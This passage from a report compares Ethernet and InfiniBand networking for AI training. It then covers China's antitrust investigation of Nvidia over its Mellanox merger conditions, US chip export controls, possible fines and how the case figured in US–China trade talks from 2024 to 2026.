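Large operators have shown that Ethernet can handle AI training, despite doubts customers expressed to the European Commission in 2019. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its largest, on an Ethernet network using RoCE, with some switches from Arista and others of Meta's own design. It trained smaller versions on Nvidia's Quantum InfiniBand. Both networks gave each GPU 400 Gb/s, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its engineers tuned them to equivalent performance. This is better evidence than a supplier's benchmark because Meta had no equipment to sell, but Meta did not publish a controlled comparison of the two networks.

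The tuning took considerable work. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi et al., 2024) describes how Meta's first routing method caused the collisions that adaptive routing is meant to prevent. Meta's engineers then split each large stream into several smaller ones that could take different paths, which improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%. A company without such engineers might reasonably pay more for a network that works well from the start.

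DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured the latency of InfiniBand and RoCE in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). A 64-byte message between servers on the same switch took 2.8 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.6 over RoCE. Between servers on different switches, it took 3.7 and 5.6 microseconds. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3 over InfiniBand, on GPUs that Nvidia made with a slower NVLink to comply with American export limits.

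InfiniBand was therefore faster, but the gap is negligible for a large all-reduce. In a ring of 1,024 GPUs, those delays add up over 2,046 transfers to about 8 milliseconds on InfiniBand and 11 on RoCE, while moving the data itself takes 5.6 seconds. The gap matters more for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, which produce many small messages because they send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. DeepSeek also noted that InfiniBand costs more and that its switches have fewer ports.

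Ethernet's supporters want to make the necessary features standard. In 2023, AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others founded the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which published its first full specification in June 2025. The design spreads packets over many paths, accepts them out of order and recovers from losses without stopping the network. Spectrum-X offers similar functions, but Ultra Ethernet should let customers combine switches and adapters from different companies. Broadcom makes the chips in many of the switches that compete with Nvidia's, including most of Arista's.

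Nvidia remains a major Ethernet supplier despite these rivals. In autumn 2025 it announced that Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would use Spectrum-X switches, although Meta and Microsoft had helped found the rival consortium. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that Spectrum-X was "now larger than all Ethernet network peers combined". She did not say which sales she was comparing, and Ethernet is a much wider market than AI clusters. Still, by mid-2025 Spectrum-X sales had passed an annual rate of $10 billion, more than Arista's entire 2024 revenue of about $7 billion.

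These sales support part of the claim that buying Mellanox made Nvidia dominant in data centres. The purchase gave Nvidia a strong position in networking, including the Ethernet equipment that might otherwise have weakened InfiniBand's position in AI. But Nvidia already dominated GPUs before the purchase, and customers can use its GPUs without its switches, as Meta does with its Arista network. Google trains models on chips and networks it designed.

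It is harder to tell how many extra GPUs Nvidia sold because it owned Mellanox. Joint design probably helped, especially with customers who wanted a complete system that worked on delivery. But the supercomputers Summit and Sierra used both companies' products before the purchase, so the companies could get some of that benefit by cooperating as separate firms.

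## China's investigation of Nvidia and the dispute over chip exports, 2024–2026

SAMR's condition that Nvidia supply China without discrimination began to conflict with American law in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its best data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the H100. In October the government published general rules on advanced chips.

### Weaker chips for China

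The October 2022 rules required a licence only for chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links of the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the United States changed the test so that slow links no longer exempted a powerful chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less computing power but fast links and plenty of memory. That makes it poor value for training a large model but quite good at running one.

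| Chip | Difference from the chip sold elsewhere | Introduced | US licence needed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links of 400 GB/s, against 600 for the A100 | 2022 | October 2023 |
| H800 | Links of 400 GB/s, against 900 for the H100 | 2023 | October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15% of the H100's peak computing speed, with links of 900 GB/s | 2024 | April 2025 |

The link speeds in the table count both directions together.

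The export controls sharply reduced Nvidia's business in China. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage by February 2024. When the United States added the H20 chip to the controls in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

The US government reversed its position that summer and began granting H20 licences in August, expecting at least 15% of the revenue in return. But the Chinese government restricted the sales, and Nvidia could not sell its H20 stock. From February 2026 the United States also licensed small quantities of the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China, but Chinese restrictions held up most of them. The H200s that were shipped made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in May–July 2026, according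 to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026).

### State-controlled buyers and the 2020 terms

CBS News reported that the 2020 agreement had helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. It based its claim about these buyers on Chinese corporate and government filings.

According to Raw Story, the filings show that state-linked companies used H800s after the October 2023 ban, but not whether they bought them before or after it. This does not establish that any were sold illegally, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s until the ban, and the ban did not require owners to stop using them. Nvidia says it has always complied with the export rules.

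CBS had better support for its point about Mellanox equipment. Chinese companies used it to connect the weaker chips they could legally buy into systems powerful enough to train advanced AI, as DeepSeek did. This partly defeated the purpose of the export controls without necessarily violating them. It is harder to show that the 2020 terms caused the sales, because Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to sell to China anyway.

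David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, objected to Nvidia's conduct whether or not it was legal. He told CBS it was "perverse for American companies to quietly accept Beijing's demands" while attacking American restrictions in public.

Nvidia now discloses in its filings that Chinese regulators have asked about its sales in China and whether it has kept its Mellanox commitments. If this is the disclosure that CBS dated to more than three years after the agreement, Nvidia probably first published it between April 2023 and April 2024. In that case, SAMR or another Chinese agency was already asking about the conditions months before the formal investigation began.

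### From the investigation to the trade truce

SAMR announced the investigation on 9 December 2024. A week earlier, the United States had restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

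Nine months later, on 15 September 2025, SAMR announced its preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid that day to discuss tariffs and the video app TikTok. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, complained about the timing. Two days before the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry had opened two other investigations, one into American analogue chips and one into American restrictions on China's chip industry.

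Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October. On 1 November the White House published a list of China's promises, which included steps to end investigations "targeting U.S. companies in the semiconductor supply chain", among them antitrust investigations. The list did not name Nvidia, but the description fits its case.

Beijing does not appear to have publicly confirmed that promise. In its account of the truce, China's Commerce Ministry mentioned an understanding on how to handle cases involving individual companies, but did not name the companies or say that any investigation would end. The two governments may have described the same agreement in different terms, or the White House may have presented a looser understanding as a firm commitment.

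The case was still open more than a year later. In May 2026, Nvidia told investors that it could still face penalties, and it repeated the warning almost word for word in a filing on 26 August. That filing was still its latest in early December. The Next Web's *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia had missed the deadline for the next one after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* that SAMR had not yet announced a final finding.

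### What SAMR found, and what Nvidia says it found

In September 2025, SAMR announced that Nvidia had violated the Anti-Monopoly Law and the terms of the 2020 approval, and said it would investigate further. The announcement was only a few lines long and did not identify the condition, products or customers involved.

The usual explanation comes from Nvidia, which tells investors in its filings that SAMR objected to the company's compliance with American export controls. Those controls required Nvidia to offer "degraded products" in China, which SAMR supposedly considered unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

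Nvidia's explanation is probably accurate, since the company has dealt with SAMR throughout the investigation and can face legal action if it misleads investors. But the explanation also benefits Nvidia. If obeying American law is its only offence, the company looks blameless in Washington and has another argument against export controls. SAMR could have other complaints that Nvidia left out, for example about bundling GPUs with network equipment, and nobody outside the case can tell whether the explanation is complete.

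On Nvidia's account, the legal argument depends on what "non-discriminatory" means. A Chinese company that bought an H800 got slower links than an American company that bought an H100. The difference was based on the customer's location, which is discrimination in the ordinary sense. Nvidia could reply that it offered every Chinese customer the best chip it was allowed to sell and that the US government was responsible for the difference.

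Obeying a foreign government is not automatically a defence in China, and a Chinese regulator has little reason to accept it as one. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory measures that foreign states take against Chinese companies, though SAMR has not cited that law against Nvidia. When SAMR announced its finding, Nvidia said that it obeyed the law "in all respects" and would keep cooperating with the authorities.

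### Possible penalties

SAMR has not announced which penalty provision it would use. The most likely is Article 58 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which covers companies that merge in breach of the law. Before August 2022, the maximum fine was 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The amended law allows fines of up to 10% of the previous year's sales if the merger restricts competition or may do so, and up to 5 million yuan otherwise. SAMR concluded in 2020 that an unconditional merger could restrict competition, so it would probably apply the higher limit.

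Commentators disagree about whether the 10% applies to worldwide or Chinese sales because the statute refers only to "sales in the previous year". In earlier cases, Chinese regulators used sales in China. In 2015 they fined Qualcomm 8% of its Chinese sales, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 4% of its domestic sales. Both cases concerned abuse of dominance, which falls under a different article, but they are the best guide available.

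The choice of year matters almost as much. In Alibaba's case, SAMR used the year before it opened the investigation. For Nvidia, the equivalent would be roughly the financial year to January 2024, for which Nvidia (2024) reported worldwide revenue of $60.9 billion. The table also shows the following year, the last to end before the preliminary finding.

| Financial year | 10% of worldwide sales | 10% of sales in China |
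|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $6.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| To January 2025 | $13.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

The Chinese amounts are calculated from sales of $10.3 billion and $17.1 billion, which include Hong Kong. They are approximate because Nvidia assigned sales to countries by billing location, and the chips may have gone elsewhere. Nvidia (2026) announced revenue of $215.9 billion for its most recent full year, which ended in January 2026. Using a tenth of that revenue would raise the worldwide figure again, to $21.6 billion.

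SAMR can exceed these limits for especially serious violations, because Article 63 lets it multiply a fine by two to five. A $1.7 billion fine could then reach $8.5 billion, and a $13 billion fine could reach $65 billion. A fine near $65 billion would be far larger than any China has imposed in an antitrust case and would cause a crisis with Washington.

Article 58 also allows SAMR to order companies to sell shares or assets and restore the situation before the merger. That is hardly practical six years after the purchase, because Mellanox's designs are built into most of Nvidia's data-centre products and Mellanox's engineers are in Israel. SAMR could more easily restrict what Nvidia sells in China, and Nvidia specifically warns in its filings of orders against its networking business. Such orders may be a greater risk than they appear, because Nvidia may still have networking sales in China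 to lose. Its GPU sales to Chinese data centres have almost disappeared, but it describes American controls on its network equipment as only a possibility.

### The case as a bargaining chip

Many observers think China is using the investigation as leverage in trade talks. Fortune (2025) noted that Beijing has often used antitrust measures to retaliate against American export controls. Law professor Angela Zhang described this use of competition law in her 2021 book *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*.

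Timing is the main evidence linking the investigation to the dispute over chip exports. SAMR opened the case a week after new American export controls and announced its finding during US–China trade talks. Either date alone could be a coincidence, but two anonymous sources told the Financial Times that SAMR had reached its finding weeks earlier and held it back to strengthen China's position. SAMR has not confirmed their account.

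China's treatment of Google also suggests that SAMR could start and stop an investigation to suit the trade negotiations. SAMR opened an antitrust investigation of the company in February 2025, on the day new American tariffs took effect. The Financial Times reported that it dropped the case in September, days after the Madrid talks. The White House also treated the chip cases as part of the negotiations in November, when it listed their end among China's concessions.

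China has not closed the Nvidia case, which is hard to explain if the case was a bargaining chip, because Beijing apparently agreed to give it up in exchange for American concessions. One explanation is that Beijing promised only to "take steps" towards ending the investigations, with no public deadline. Keeping the case open is also useful to China, since SAMR can issue a fine whenever relations get worse and has a reason to keep the merger conditions in force.

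It is less clear how much leverage the case provides. A threat to Nvidia might encourage it to lobby harder against export controls, but it was already lobbying against them. By 2026 the company also had few data-centre sales left in China for SAMR to threaten.

### The case as ordinary enforcement

SAMR presents the investigation as an application of Chinese law, and there is a reasonable case for taking that seriously. Nvidia accepted a duty to supply China without discrimination in return for permission to complete a very profitable acquisition, and then sold China weaker chips. If SAMR ignored this, its conditions would look optional to every other company bound by them.

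China has punished breaches of merger conditions before. In 2014 SAMR's predecessor, the Commerce Ministry, fined the American disk-drive maker Western Digital 600,000 yuan for failing to keep an acquired business separate. Nvidia's filings also suggest that Chinese officials were asking about the Mellanox conditions well before December 2024. If so, SAMR was already interested in the case before the American export controls that month, though the controls may have affected when it acted.

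SAMR's conduct since then has been less like ordinary enforcement. Nvidia introduced the A800 in 2022 and openly explained why, but SAMR waited about two years to open a formal investigation. It then announced a violation without explaining it, and almost 15 months later it had published neither a reasoned decision nor a remedy.

A remedy would be difficult to design. SAMR cannot usefully order Nvidia to sell H100s that the United States forbids it to sell. It could fine the company, but Nvidia would keep breaking the condition for as long as the controls lasted. This does not make the finding wrong, since regulators sometimes punish companies caught between two countries' laws. But only the two governments can remove the cause of the violation, so the case is hard to separate from their negotiations.

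### The case as pressure to buy Chinese chips

The finding came during a wider campaign to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In late July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its chips, according to S&P Global. American politicians had proposed requiring tracking features in exported chips, which gave Beijing a reason to ask about hidden controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

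Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In the same week as SAMR's finding, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported. Chinese companies later pulled back from planned H200 purchases after guidance from Beijing, one source said in a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

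Chinese suppliers such as Huawei stood to gain from the dispute. Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from its Chinese competitors. It also said that proposed efficiency standards for data centres could exclude its products even if the United States relaxed its export controls.

The antitrust case may have helped promote Chinese chips by making Nvidia look like a legally risky supplier. But officials could promote them more directly by telling companies what not to buy, as they did in the summer of 2025. SAMR also opened the case in December 2024, more than half a year before the campaign against Nvidia's H20 chip, when Chinese companies were still buying it in large numbers.

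According to Nvidia, SAMR accused it of selling Chinese customers chips that were too weak. The obvious remedy would be for Nvidia to sell them better chips, which would make it harder for Huawei to compete. Since August 2025, Chinese officials have blocked chips that the United States was willing to license, including the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. This weakens any claim that Nvidia is still discriminating against China by withholding better products, although it does not excuse what Nvidia sold in earlier years.
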